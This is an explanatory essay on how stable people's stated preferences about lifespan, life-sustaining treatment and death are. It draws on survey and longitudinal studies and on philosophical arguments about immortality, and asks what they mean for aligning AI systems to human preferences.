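# Are human preferences about lifespan and death stable enough for AI to align to?

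## What counts as a stable preference about death

Most people can say how old they hope to get, which treatments they would refuse, and what they would find worse than dying. Researchers call these answers stated preferences, to distinguish them from what people choose or would choose. Doctors and courts have long had to decide how much weight to give such answers. AI developers now face the same problem, because they want to build systems that act on what people want, and people's answers about death often change.

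Ruth, an invented example, tells an interviewer at 45 that she would like to live to 90. When the interviewer asks how long she would want to live if her good health were guaranteed, she says 120. That same year she signs an advance directive, a document that states which treatment she wants if she later cannot decide. In it she refuses mechanical ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient. At 70 she arrives in hospital with severe pneumonia, still able to speak for herself. The doctor offers ventilation and she accepts.

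Ruth's change of mind about the ventilator is not unusual. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, a systematic review of studies of older people with several chronic illnesses, found that most would accept ventilation or resuscitation in their present state of health, but fewer would if they were terminally ill or dependent on others.

### Why training methods assume a fixed preference

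An AI is aligned to a person's preference when it acts to bring about what she prefers. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives the common, somewhat wider definition that AI systems should act in accordance with human preferences, values or intentions. To train a system this way, developers need the preference in a form that a computer can use, usually a reward function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for those the person likes better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant method for language models, people compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly.

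*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that most such methods treat the preference as static. This can misrepresent someone like Ruth, whose view changed. A common model of human choice makes the probability of an option proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the option's expected value to the person and β is how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, the chance that Ruth accepts ventilation is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d)), where d is the value to her of accepting minus the value of refusing. Suppose a system has ten records of her view, five refusals from her forties and five acceptances from her week in hospital. If d has to stay the same throughout, the best fit is an even chance each time, which puts d at zero. The model therefore treats Ruth as indifferent between accepting and refusing ventilation, which she never was.

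*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes two ways an AI can end up with a fixed target. Developers may choose one set of values or desired behaviours and train the AI towards it. Or a personalised assistant may infer what its user currently wants and take that as the target, which fits her better but still doesn't change when her preferences do.

The assumption that a person's preferences stay the same is often harmless. It works well enough for choosing groceries, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept it for systems that deal with a person over a short period. But an advance directive can go unused for twenty-five years, and the person's preferences may change in that time.

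### Four different things to want

Some of Ruth's answers appear to conflict only because they are about different things. Surveys and doctors often fail to distinguish between four things people have preferences about.

A person's desired lifespan is the age she says she would want to live to. Her feelings about that distant future influence her answer. In the two samples studied in *Aging-related fears and their associations with ideal life expectancy*, the average was in the late eighties, and people who feared death more named higher ages.

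The wish to go on living now is closer to a drive than a plan. *Ageist Attitudes Are Associated with Will-to-Live* defines will to live as the psychological expression of a person's commitment and desire to continue living, and *To Live or Die*, a study of centenarians, ties it to the present. A man who once named 85 as his ideal age can still very much want to go on living at 96.

A treatment is a means, so a choice about it depends on what it is like, how likely it is to work and what state it would leave the patient in. A patient may refuse a ventilator because she dreads the machine, while hoping to recover without it.

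*What a wish to die can mean* (Ohnsorge, Gudat and Rehmann-Sutter, 2014) defines a wish to die as a wish for death to come, and a wish to live as a wish for life to continue. It treats acceptance of dying as an attitude rather than a wish, because acceptance does not involve wanting to die. The study drew on 116 interviews with thirty terminally ill cancer patients in Switzerland, their relatives and their carers. Patients could wish to live and wish to die at the same time. Some of those who wished to die looked forward to death without thinking of hastening it, while others asked for help in dying or acted to hasten it. The classification includes refusing life support only when the patient intends the refusal to hasten death.

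Balaguer, Monforte-Royo and colleagues (2016), in *An International Consensus Definition of the Wish to Hasten Death*, report a narrower definition that a panel of 24 experts settled on over three rounds. It describes a reaction to suffering in which a patient with a life-threatening condition sees no way out except to speed up death. The definition excludes people who accept that death is near and people who hope to die naturally, even soon. Balaguer and colleagues sought a consensus because the palliative care literature used terms such as "wish to die" and "desire to hasten death" interchangeably. Reviews of preference change can also combine preferences about different things. *Exploring older people’s end-of-life care preferences over time* covers studies of specific treatments, euthanasia, quality versus length of life, and the preferred place of death.

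Because these preferences are separate, an AI that has to infer one from another may be wrong. Ruth's signed refusal of ventilation is poor evidence that she wants to die, and her wish to reach 90 does not mean she consents to every procedure that might get her there.

### Why an answer moves

Even when the object stays the same, an answer can move for at least five reasons.

- Random noise: Ruth says 90 on Monday and 88 on Thursday, and nothing lies behind the difference.
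- Framing: she agrees to an operation that 90% of patients survive and declines one that kills 10%.
- A changed outcome or new information: she says 120 instead of 90 once the interviewer guarantees good health.
- Experience of a new condition: at 45 she cannot imagine life in a wheelchair, and at 72, after a year in one, she finds it perfectly liveable.
- Influence by others: she turns against a feeding tube after a relative tells her repeatedly what her care costs the family.

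A framing effect is a change of answer when the same outcome is described in different words. A guarantee of health changes the outcome itself, so a person who answers differently when it is added has not contradicted herself. The two cases look alike on a questionnaire because the wording changes in both. Paula de Couto, Rupprecht and colleagues (2024), in *Willingness to Live Under Impairment*, studied the opposite condition, life with an impairment, among 790 Germans aged 39 to 90. In middle age, those who feared becoming a burden and those who attached more importance to health were less willing to live on with an impairment. Such people could name a high age for a healthy life and a low one for an impaired life and still have stable preferences.

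Why an answer changed matters more than how much it changed, because each reason calls for a different response. Averaging repeated answers reduces noise. Asking the question in several equivalent wordings helps detect framing effects, and an answer that appears under only one wording deserves distrust. If an answer depends on a stipulated condition, that condition has to be recorded with it. Changes that follow experience are harder to judge. Ruth may have learned something about wheelchairs, or she may have come to want only what she can still have, which philosophers call an adaptive preference. If a relative has worn her down, her latest answer may be the worst guide to what she wants.

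How often people change their answers is a poor guide to whether the changes matter, as an experiment on organ allocation shows. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants completed three to five sessions within about two weeks and saw six of the pairs twice in every session. On average, they departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, more often for pairs that involved harder trade-offs. Some also came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They might have been tired, in which case an AI should ignore their later answers, or they might have been working out what they really cared about, in which case it should follow those answers. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone cannot distinguish the two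 explanations; researchers have to ask people for their reasons. The participants were deciding about strangers, but the same difficulty applies to preferences about one's own death. Ruth's single reversal in twenty-five years may deserve a great deal of attention even if a 20% variation in someone's answers deserves none.

Large health surveys have the same limit. In *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021) found that 700 of 5,646 older Americans switched at least once in eight years between limiting treatment in a living will and not limiting it. Any of the five reasons could have produced that count, so they needed data on changes in pain, diagnoses and daily functioning to test whether health explained the switches.

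People asked about death may also have no existing preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined 44 cases in which a person rated exactly the same chatbot exchange more than once and gave clearly different scores. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no view and answered only because someone asked. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. The 44 cases were selected for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are. Still, a healthy 45-year-old filling in a form about ventilators may well have no view, or may construct one on the spot.

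### Stable across time, wordings and populations

A preference is stable across time if a person gives the same answer each time they are asked the same question about the same outcome. Their response instability is the share of times they answer differently. Keswani and colleagues compute a related measure, stability, which is the fraction of times a person gives their own most frequent answer. Someone who chooses patient A over patient B eight times out of ten has a stability of 0.8. With two options, the lowest possible stability is 0.5, which means the person chose each option equally often.

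How stable a person's preferences look depends on how finely we describe them. In *Same, same, but different?*, Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman (2021) asked 52 Swedish adults to pick their ten highest priorities for the end of life from a deck of cards, twice, roughly six to twelve months apart. The median participant kept 60% of their original cards. Participants could also write a card of their own, and one participant's top priority changed from having their teddy bear to having a right to euthanasia. The values and reasoning participants gave for their choices changed less than the choices themselves.

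A preference is stable across wordings if a person gives the same answer to equivalent descriptions of an outcome. When Ghafouri and colleagues compared harm ratings that the same person had given to equivalent requests worded differently, 16.7% of the comparisons differed by more than 30 points out of 100. Measured stability also depends partly on the method of measurement. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which covers 358 measures of people's appetite for risk, found that self-reports of general tendencies and of how often people do risky things were much more stable over time than results from behavioural tasks.

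A population's preferences are stable if the distribution of its members' answers stays the same, even if every member's answer changes. In the following invented example, four people say how long they want to live, then answer again five years later.

| Person | First answer | Second answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90 | 75 | −15 |
| Daniel | 75 | 90 | +15 |
| Mei | 100 | 85 | −15 |
| Tomás | 85 | 100 | +15 |
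| Average | 87.5 | 87.5 | 0 |

The average has not moved, and neither has the set of ages named. Each person has moved by fifteen years.

The share of patients who hold a preference can stay steady while individual patients change their minds. Etkind, Lovell and colleagues (2020), in *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, interviewed frail older people in London up to three times over six months. The share who ranked extending life as their top priority was 9%, then 8%, then 9%. Yet of those who answered at least twice, 82% changed their top priority at least once. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reports the same pattern on a larger scale. The distribution of opinions in European surveys barely shifts from year to year, while studies that follow individuals find frequent changes. An AI that learned the London percentages could forecast next year's percentages very well and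 still be wrong about most of the patients.

Psychologists often use a weaker standard, which *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* recommends to economists. Under this standard, preferences are stable if people keep their rank relative to one another, though their levels may change. If everyone in a town raised their desired lifespan by ten years, the ranking would be perfectly stable. This standard is useful for comparing people, but a doctor can't use it to learn what one of them wants.

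### No later self to ask

With most preferences, a person can correct an assistant that guesses wrong. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to help her order food such as a burger. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow, and the question is harder if the assistant can influence what she wants. But Alice can object to whatever it does, and it can act differently at her next meal.

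Death cannot be reversed, and it removes the person whose approval or objection would settle whether the decision was right. If the hospital had followed Ruth's directive when she would have accepted the ventilator, she could not have protested afterwards. A system that learns from complaints could not distinguish her silence from satisfaction. Research on stability has the same gap. Twelve people died during the study by Etkind and colleagues, and their last answers about extending life became final only because nobody could ask them again.

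Wrongly keeping a patient alive is usually easier to correct than wrongly letting her die. A patient put on a ventilator against her real wishes may wake and say so, and the doctors can then withdraw it. This is a good argument for delay when the reason behind a wish to die is unclear and someone can still talk to the patient. It is a much weaker argument for always prolonging life. The extra weeks may be what she wanted to avoid, and a rule that always chose survival would override settled refusals along with passing ones. Delay also doesn't help if she will never again be able to decide, because somebody will still have to act on an answer she gave earlier.

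## Surveys of how long people want to live

Surveys usually measure desired lifespan by asking people for an age. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 178* (2025) asked 8,750 US adults from 2 to 8 September 2025, "If you had a choice, until what age would you want to live?" Most typed a whole number from 0 to 200 online, and some answered by telephone.

| Desired lifespan | Share of adults |
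|---|---|
| 80 or younger | 25% |
| 81–90 | 29% |
| 91–100 | 27% |
| 101–120 | 6% |
| 121 or older | 5% |
| No answer | 8% |

The median answer was 90 and the mean was 91. The mean depends partly on the limit of 200, because anyone who typed a higher number was told to enter 200 instead. If the 5% in the top group had all typed 121, the mean would be about four years lower than if they had all typed 200, but the median would be the same.

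The ages people wanted to reach did not always match their group's life expectancy. Pew Research Center's *On average, Americans want to live until they’re 91* reports that men wanted to live to 93 on average and women to 88, although American women live about five years longer than men. Black Americans, whose life expectancy at birth is 74, wanted to reach 95 on average. Asian Americans wanted to reach 85, which is also their life expectancy.

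When Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2013 how long they would like to live, the median answer was also 90. For *Living to 120 and Beyond*, the report on that survey, interviewers telephoned 2,012 adults, whereas most people in 2025 typed their answers in private. Some people may be more willing to type 150 than to say it to a stranger. The share who wanted to live past 100 was 9% in 2013 and 11% in 2025, and the change of method could account for a difference that small. The change of method is less likely to have hidden a real shift in the median, because the two effects would have had to cancel out almost exactly. But Pew questioned different people each time, so the matching medians don't show whether any one person's answer stayed the same over those twelve years.

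The 2013 interviewers then described medical treatments that would slow ageing and let people live to at least 120. Most respondents (56%) said they would not want the treatments, yet 68% thought most other people would. Pew deliberately left it vague how healthy a 120-year-old would be, and 54% of respondents had heard nothing about the idea before the call. They may have pictured good health for other people and frailty for themselves, or been reluctant to admit to a wish they readily attributed to others. An AI would reach opposite conclusions about whether most Americans want such treatments depending on whether it relied on what people said about themselves or about each other.

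### What happens when researchers guarantee good health

In *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (2016), Donner, Fortney and colleagues argued that people name low ages because they wrongly assume they would be frail in the extra years. To test this, they asked 1,000 people to choose between living to 85, 120 or 150, or living indefinitely. Each person chose under three scenarios, in which they would stay youthful in both mind and body, only in mind, or only in body.

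When guaranteed a youthful mind and body, 797 of the 1,000 respondents chose to live to 120 or longer, and 20% chose 85. About 42% of the whole sample chose an unlimited life (53.1% of the 797). In the scenarios that guaranteed only a youthful mind or only a youthful body, 65.3% chose 85, and seven in ten of them switched to 120 or longer when guaranteed both.

The effect was much smaller in the paper's second sample, 1,500 people reached through Google Surveys. In that sample, 74.4% wanted to live to 120 or longer with health guaranteed, compared with 57.4% without the guarantee, a difference of 17 percentage points. In the first sample, the difference was about 45 points, with roughly 80% choosing 120 or longer with the guarantee and 35% without it.

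Part of the discrepancy probably comes from what Donner and colleagues compared. They didn't ask their first sample the ordinary question, which doesn't mention health. They compared full youthfulness with a long life in which either the mind or the body ages, which is also a stipulation about health, and a grim one. The 65.3% also seems to pool the two partial scenarios, since the paper's later counts add up to 653 people who chose 85 in one or the other. In the second sample, they compared a guarantee with no guarantee, which is closer to the comparison relevant to the argument, so 17 points is the better estimate of the effect.

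The answer options also matter. The median American in Pew's surveys wants to reach 90, but the first sample couldn't choose that age. Someone who wanted to reach 98 had to choose 85 or 120. In 2025, 27% of Pew's respondents named an age between 91 and 100, so a slight influence on which option people chose could have shifted many answers by 35 years. Respondents also saw all three scenarios, which differed only in health, so they could tell that the researchers expected health to matter and may have adjusted their answers to suit.

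Both samples came from commercial online services, and people who agree to take part may differ from other Americans in unmeasured ways. Interest in science was the main predictor of people switching their choice from 85 years to a longer life. Of the 622 people with some interest, 445 switched, compared with 13 of the 31 with none.

The paper calls for more public money for ageing research, and one of its authors is affiliated with the Health Extension Foundation. The authors declared no commercial or financial conflict. Their position may have influenced which figures they put first, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. The abstract says that guaranteeing health shifts answers towards longer lives "by an order of magnitude". That fits a comparison between their 42% and the fewer than 1% who chose an unlimited life in an earlier poll reported in the *New York Times*, but not a rise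 from 57.4% to 74.4%.

Later writers have mostly repeated the larger contrast, sometimes inaccurately. The review *Bridging expectations and science* reports that 79.7% wanted to live beyond 120, but the option was 120 or longer. It also reports that 65.3% chose 85 "without health guarantees", but those people had a guarantee of one kind or the other.

Two other studies guaranteed good health and got much lower answers. *Elders' Attitudes toward Extending the Healthy Life Span* (Cicirelli, 2011) asked 109 Americans aged 60 to 99 how many more years they would like to live if they knew they could stay healthy, and let them give any number. The average came to an age of 93, according to *Preferred life expectancy and the association with hypothetical adverse life scenarios* (Skirbekk, Langballe and Strand, 2021). This is only two years above Pew's mean, which came with no guarantee of health.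 Cicirelli's volunteers were 77 on average, so they may have given lower answers than younger people would. Still, about a fifth of them had a somewhat favourable attitude to living for ever.

The other study, *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications* (Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is based on door-to-door interviews with 2,003 adults in Singapore in the summer of 2024. Interviewers asked how long people would want to live if they could keep optimal physical and mental health for ever. About 65% chose 60 to 90 years, and only about 8% chose more than 120. At most about 35% therefore wanted to live past 90, while 80% of Donner's first sample wanted to reach at least 120.

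Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that culture explains the difference, citing earlier evidence that people in Hong Kong and Taiwan want shorter lives than Americans and Germans. The answer options could also explain some of it. Singaporeans who wanted a little more than 90 years could choose a band that began just above 90, but Americans who wanted a little more than 85 had to choose 120. The Singapore result also doesn't show that guaranteeing health has no effect there, because all the answers were given with that guarantee. *Awareness, knowledge, and motivations about lifespan, healthspan, and Healthy Longevity Medicine* (Wang, Szücs and colleagues, 2025) describes plans to use the survey in eight countries. Using the same options everywhere should make it easier to separate the effects of culture from those of questionnaire design.

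A desired lifespan may also reveal little about people's choices. In the Singapore data, people who wanted longer lives were no more willing than others to take medicines meant to optimise their health. Willingness depended far more on whether people thought the medicines would work.

### Whether the lower answer is a mistake

A guarantee of health could change how long someone says she wants to live, even if her first answer wasn't a mistake. Suppose Ruth values a year in good health at +1 and a year in poor health at −1, and let p(t) be the chance she gives herself of being healthy at age t. Another year at that age is worth p(t) − (1 − p(t)), or 2p(t) − 1, which is positive when p(t) is above one half. If she expects her chances to drop below one half at 90, she will say 90. If the interviewer guarantees her health, p(t) equals 1 at every age, and she has a reason to say 120 or more even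 though her values haven't changed.

Ruth has made an error only if her estimate of p(t) is wrong. Today, it is realistic to expect some bad years at the end of life. Wang and colleagues put the worldwide gap between how long people live and how long they stay free of disease at about nine years. Donner and colleagues cite research in which people who lived to 110 or more had age-related diseases for about the last 5% of their lives, compared with 18% for a control group. These people show that a very long life can be mostly healthy, but they are extremely rare, and Ruth can't choose to age as they did.

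Advocates of life extension have a better argument when the question is about future treatments. The blog Fight Aging! describes the assumption that a longer life would mean more years of poor health as the "Tithonus error", after the figure in Greek myth who received eternal life without eternal youth. Its article *The Expectation of a Poor Quality of Later Life* argues that ageing is accumulated damage to cells and tissues, so a treatment can greatly extend life only by repairing that damage, which would also improve health. If this is right, anyone who refuses such a treatment for fear of decades in a nursing home has misunderstood what it would do. But Pew's 2025 question mentioned no treatment, so people who answered it with ordinary ageing in mind did not make this mistake.

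There is also some evidence that low answers don't come mainly from dread of illness. If they did, the people most afraid of illness should name the lowest ages. But in the first of the two German samples in *Aging-related fears and their associations with ideal life expectancy*, fear of age-related diseases had almost no correlation with desired lifespan (−0.03). People who feared disease but not death did name the shortest lives, though the combination explained only about half a percent of the differences between people. Someone can expect to become frail without being very afraid of it, but if frailty were the main reason for low answers, one would still expect a stronger correlation.

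Health can't be all that Donner's respondents considered either. Even when guaranteed youthfulness for as long as they lived, 20% of the first sample chose to live to 85, and about 37% chose 120 or 150 over an unlimited life. Some may have found a longer life hard to imagine, and others may have thought, as some philosophers do, that an endless life would lose its point.

Surveys that guarantee good health measure how much people want healthy years, while surveys without that guarantee measure how much they want the years they expect to get. If someone wanted to live to 120 only in good health, an AI that stored the number without the condition might press for aggressive treatment that would give her unhealthy years she didn't want.

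The age someone names is not necessarily a limit, either. Donner and colleagues note that 38% of Pew's respondents in 2013 said they would want treatments to live to at least 120. Only 9% had named an age above 100 earlier in the same interview, and roughly another 8% had named none, so at least a fifth must have named an age of 100 or less and then said they would want the treatments. Pew described the treatments as slowing the ageing process, which may have suggested better health. An AI that took these respondents' first answer as the age at which they would want to stop living would still have been wrong.

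When people have to choose between health and length of life, most choose health. *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) reports on a poll of 1,000 US adults that *National Geographic* commissioned. In the poll, 64% preferred a shorter life without physical or mental decline to a longer one with the frailty of old age. If they could, 61% would pause their biological age at a particular year. But respondents were less willing to make sacrifices for extra healthy years. For ten more, a third would give up alcohol for good, 16% would delay retirement, and nearly a fifth would give up nothing.

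### How imagined misfortunes shorten the desired lifespan

Skirbekk and his co-authors used interviews from 2017 to 2019 with 825 people aged 60 or over in Oppland, then a largely rural county in Norway. Interviewers first asked, "If you could choose freely, until what age would you wish to live?" The average answer was 91.4, very close to Pew's figure. The interviewers then described six misfortunes and asked whether each would make the person want a shorter life, a longer one or neither.

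Dementia had the strongest effect, with 89% saying they would want a somewhat or substantially shorter life if they had it. The figure was 85% for chronic pain, 71% for becoming a burden to society, 66% for loneliness and 56% for poverty. Among married people, it was 62% for the death of their spouse. Skirbekk and colleagues did not ask people how long they would want to live under each condition, so the results don't show how many years the prospect of dementia takes off the typical answer.

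Only the 280 people who had no chronic pain at the time were asked the question about pain. Those who did have chronic pain, in the back or joints, wanted to live only 1.3 years less on average than those who didn't, after adjustment for age and sex. People who often or occasionally felt lonely wanted to live about one year less than everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. People without chronic pain may have imagined far worse pain than the others had, or people in pain may have found that life was still worth living. The data can't distinguish between these explanations because the two groups were different people, each interviewed once. Either way, what healthy people say about pain may be a poor guide to what people in pain want.

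Circumstances affected the other answers too. Single people were less likely than married people to say that loneliness would make them want a shorter life. Highly educated people were more likely than those with the least schooling to say this about dementia, and less likely to say it about poverty.

Desired lifespan also rose with age, from 90.2 years among people in their early sixties to 96.2 among those 85 and over. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because an 88-year-old who wants to keep living has to name an age above 88. The oldest group was 88.6 years old on average, so they wanted between seven and eight more years, while the youngest group wanted about 28 more.

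Only 14% of the people invited were included in the analysis, which probably matters more for the average than for the order of the six misfortunes. Strand, Skirbekk and colleagues (2021) report in *Cohort profile* that 41% of participants in the wider survey had higher education, compared with 28% in the county, and think participants were probably also healthier. Weighting the answers corrected for education but could not correct for health. Sick people who declined the interview might have named lower ages.

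### Three attitudes to a long life

People also differ in what would make a long life worth having. Rupprecht (2023), in *Ideal Life Expectancy*, presents three mindsets that she described with the psychologist Frieder Lang. Someone with an essentialist mindset sees ageing as a biological process to be overcome and would like to live without limit. A medicalist wants a long life only if it is healthy. A stoicist accepts illness and loss as part of a long life, as long as it keeps its dignity and meaning. The same person can combine these mindsets, for instance by accepting a bad hip as part of a long life but wanting a long life only if it is free of dementia.

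If the distinction is sound, it helps explain why a guarantee of health changes some people's answers and not others'. The guarantee should matter most to medicalists. Essentialists would want a very long life anyway, though they would presumably also want to enjoy it, and stoicists might see no reason to change their answer. In that case, an AI that assumed everyone wanted to live thirty years longer whenever medicine improved would misjudge the stoicists.

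So far the evidence for the mindsets is indirect. Lang and Rupprecht asked 1,678 people in Germany, Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United States how long they wanted to live and how long they expected to live, and treated the gap as a clue to their mindset. About 36% gave the same age for both, 53% wanted to live longer than they expected to, and 12% wanted to die sooner than they expected to. People who said they looked calmly towards the end of life wanted lifespans closer to the ones they expected. That looks like stoicism, but it could also be an adaptive preference, if they had come to want whatever they thought they would get.

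Health had a more complicated effect. Among people who felt unwell, those who expected to die early wanted to live much longer than they expected, while those who expected long lives wanted much shorter ones. Rupprecht interprets this pattern as a sign of the medicalist mindset. A sick person who expects to die at 65 may hope for more time, while one who expects to reach 95 in the same condition may dread the extra thirty years.

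### The same people asked again

Few researchers have asked the same people more than once how long they want to live. Strand and colleagues, who interviewed people in Norway, plan no second round. The best evidence comes from Germany, where Lang and Rupprecht compared the answers that 194 adults gave in 2012 and 2016 to the question "To what age would you like to live?" In 2016, 33% named the same age as in 2012, 36% named a lower age (by 8.5 years on average), and 31% named a higher age (by 8.2 years on average). These changes nearly cancelled out, so the group's average fell by only about half a year.

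The correlation between the first and second answers was 0.57, where 1 would mean that the first answers predicted the second perfectly and 0 that they didn't predict them at all. People's estimates of how long they expected to live were steadier, with a correlation of 0.79, which suggests that people change their minds more about how long they want to live.

Desired lifespan is more stable over shorter periods. Cicirelli reports a correlation of 0.80 over six months for his version of the question, which guaranteed good health. Rupprecht and her colleagues questioned 1,042 adults in Germany in spring 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, and again at the end of that year. The correlation was 0.82, and the average stayed at about 88. Over that period, the participants' fear of death declined and they felt they had less future left. Average desired lifespan therefore does not seem to follow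 every change in how people feel about death. Individual answers still changed, and the standard deviation of the changes was about 5.6 years.

The short-term figures suggest that some of the movement in answers over four years was a real change in what people wanted. If people's wishes barely shift in six or eight months, a correlation of about 0.8 over that time mostly reflects how reliably they answer. The four-year correlation of 0.57 should then be roughly 0.8 times the correlation between people's real wishes at the start and end. That puts the correlation between their real wishes at about 0.71, still well below 1. This calculation is rough because it combines different samples and slightly different questions.

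Nobody has established what caused that change. Lang and Rupprecht suspect shifts in health, beliefs and circumstances, but they did not test whether the people who had become ill were the ones who lowered their answers. Without that information, an AI could not tell whether the old answer was out of date or the new one was a temporary response to a bad year. An AI that relied in 2016 on these 194 people's answers from 2012 would have had the right age for one person in three and would have been wrong by about eight years on average for the rest.

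## Wanting one more day and wanting an endless life

The German adults who changed their answers had to name an age that was often decades away. It is much easier to say whether you want to be alive tomorrow, and most people would give the same answer on almost every day of their lives. Some writers have tried to infer from this that anyone who would always choose a little more life wants to live for ever.

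The philosopher Thomas Nagel writes in *The view from nowhere* (1986) that, given a choice between living for another week and dying in five minutes, he would always choose the week. He concludes "by a version of mathematical induction" that he would be glad to live forever. He makes an exception only for a death that prevents something even worse. The hero of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes a similar argument about days. In chapter 39, Harry says that he wants to live one more day and will still want this tomorrow, so he wants to live forever.

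Mathematical induction proves that something is true of every whole number by showing that it is true of the first number and that, whenever it is true of one number, it is true of the next. Here is the argument applied to Ruth.

1. Today, Ruth wants to be alive tomorrow.
2. If Ruth wants on any given day to be alive the next day, she will want the same thing again when the next day comes.
3. So on every future day, Ruth will want to be alive the day after.
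4. So today, Ruth wants to be alive on every future day.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but step 4 does not follow from step 3. Step 3 describes a series of wishes, each held on a different day and reaching one day ahead, whereas step 4 describes a single wish, held today, that covers all the days at once. The British philosopher A. W. Moore identified this gap in a newspaper column, *The thought police* (1999), where he writes that he might be appalled at the thought of living for ever and still never want the next five minutes to be his last. Similarly, someone who wants one more episode each time one ends may watch television until dawn, though she would have rejected that plan at eight in the evening.

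A series of sensible choices can lead to the result the chooser likes least. Suppose an immortal has savings that grow every year, and she doesn't mind waiting to spend them. Each year she does better to wait another year, so she never spends any of the money. The economist Tjalling Koopmans called this kind of problem the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge" (Greene 2017, *Value in Very Long Lives*).

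Moore thinks that death is bad and that immortality would be no better than a mortal life. He argues that death takes away opportunities to create and discover meaning, but that life could not have meaning without the structure mortality gives it. He sees no contradiction between these views, though he thinks that if both are right, human existence is tragic.

The argument works better as a challenge. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky starts from the judgement that it is good to save a six-year-old from a train and to cure a sick 45-year-old. He argues that anyone who thinks it would be bad to extend the life and health of a 150-year-old should say at what age life stops being good, and why. That is a fair question, but failing to name an exact age doesn't show that there is no limit. A party can go on too long even if nobody can name the minute when it did. A limit also doesn't have to be a special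 exception. In the earlier calculation about Ruth's health, the same rule applied at every age, and extra years stopped being worth having once her chance of good health fell below one half. If her health were guaranteed, the rule would set a limit only if something else got worse with time.

### How long a daily wish would last

Step 2 of the induction is a prediction about Ruth, and even a very small daily chance of error adds up. Suppose a person who wants to go on living has a 0.9999 probability of still wanting to the next day. The share of people who still have the wish after n days is then 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to one half when n = ln 2 / −ln 0.9999, or about 6,930 days (19 years). After fifty years, only 16% would still have it. Most people seem to keep the wish for longer than that, so the real daily chance of losing it must usually be lower than 1 in 10,000. For half of people to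 keep it for 1,000 years, that chance would have to be about 2 in a million, and for a million years, about 2 in a billion.

Nagel's weekly choice is also riskier than it looks, because a single refusal is final. Suppose one week in a thousand, at random, is so bad that Ruth would choose to die. She would have an even chance of being dead within about 13 years. If she died only after choosing death two weeks in a row, that figure would rise to about 13,000 years. In practice, this delay would help much less, because grief and depression can last for months, which makes bad weeks cluster.

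These calculations assume that everyone has the same daily chance of losing the wish to live, but people differ. If a tenth of people had a daily chance of 1 in a million and the rest had a chance of 1 in 10,000, then after a century about four in five of those who still wanted to live would come from that tenth. Any 150-year-olds who still wanted to live could therefore be a poor guide to how other people would feel at that age.

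### Williams on boredom and character

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a long enough life would exhaust anyone's reasons for continuing it. His example is Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek, who has lived to 342 with the help of an elixir. She is in good health but has become bored and detached, and she refuses another dose that would give her three hundred more years.

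Williams distinguishes between conditional and categorical desires, which Greene illustrates with a visit to the dentist. Ruth's desire to have a tooth repaired is conditional because she wants it only if she is going to go on living, and it gives her no reason to do so. A categorical desire gives her a reason to stay alive, as a wish to see her granddaughter grow up might. Someone who has lost all her categorical desires may still have preferences about her dinner, but she has no reason to stay alive.

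The argument is then a dilemma. Suppose Ruth's character stays the same. For Williams, her character consists of the experiences she has had and those she is inclined to seek, and both sets are finite. Given enough time, she will have had every kind of experience that appeals to her, and she will become bored and lose her categorical desires.

If instead she changes completely, or lives a series of separate lives, forgetting each one when the next begins, she may never be bored. But Williams sets two conditions for a long life that she could reasonably want now. The person living it must be Ruth, and the life must be suitably related to the aims for which she now wants to survive. A future with different loves and work, and no memory of the present ones, seems to fail the second condition even if it meets the first. Philosophers who think a person survives only through memory can go further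 and say that Ruth would no longer exist.

As Greene points out, the dilemma applies even to a finite life if it is long enough to use up the experiences that suit a person's character. So if Williams is right, 1,000 years might already be too long.

Ruth might avoid this problem by changing gradually. At 45 she cares about things that would have bored her at 15, and nobody thinks a different person has taken her place. But gradual change has the same gap as Nagel's induction, because each decade of her life may be closely connected to the next even though the first has almost nothing in common with the hundredth. As Greene explains, the philosopher David Lewis held that someone who lived as long as the biblical Methuselah might really be many people whose lives overlap. If so, Ruth's wish for another thousand years may partly be a wish for other people to exist.

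Someone who rejects Lewis's view still has to say what Ruth would want. She might want her present loves and projects to continue, or she might just want to be alive, whatever she cares about by then. Williams's objection that a changed life would not serve her aims applies only to the first wish. Many people probably have both wishes to some degree.

### Pleasures that bear repeating

John Martin Fischer, an American philosopher, replied to Williams by distinguishing kinds of pleasure. Some pleasures exhaust themselves, as when a person who climbs a mountain to prove that she can may not want to climb it again. Others are repeatable, such as good food, music, sex and the company of friends. People tire of these if they have them constantly, but the appetite returns after a rest. A life with enough repeatable pleasures, suitably spaced, need not become boring merely because it is long.

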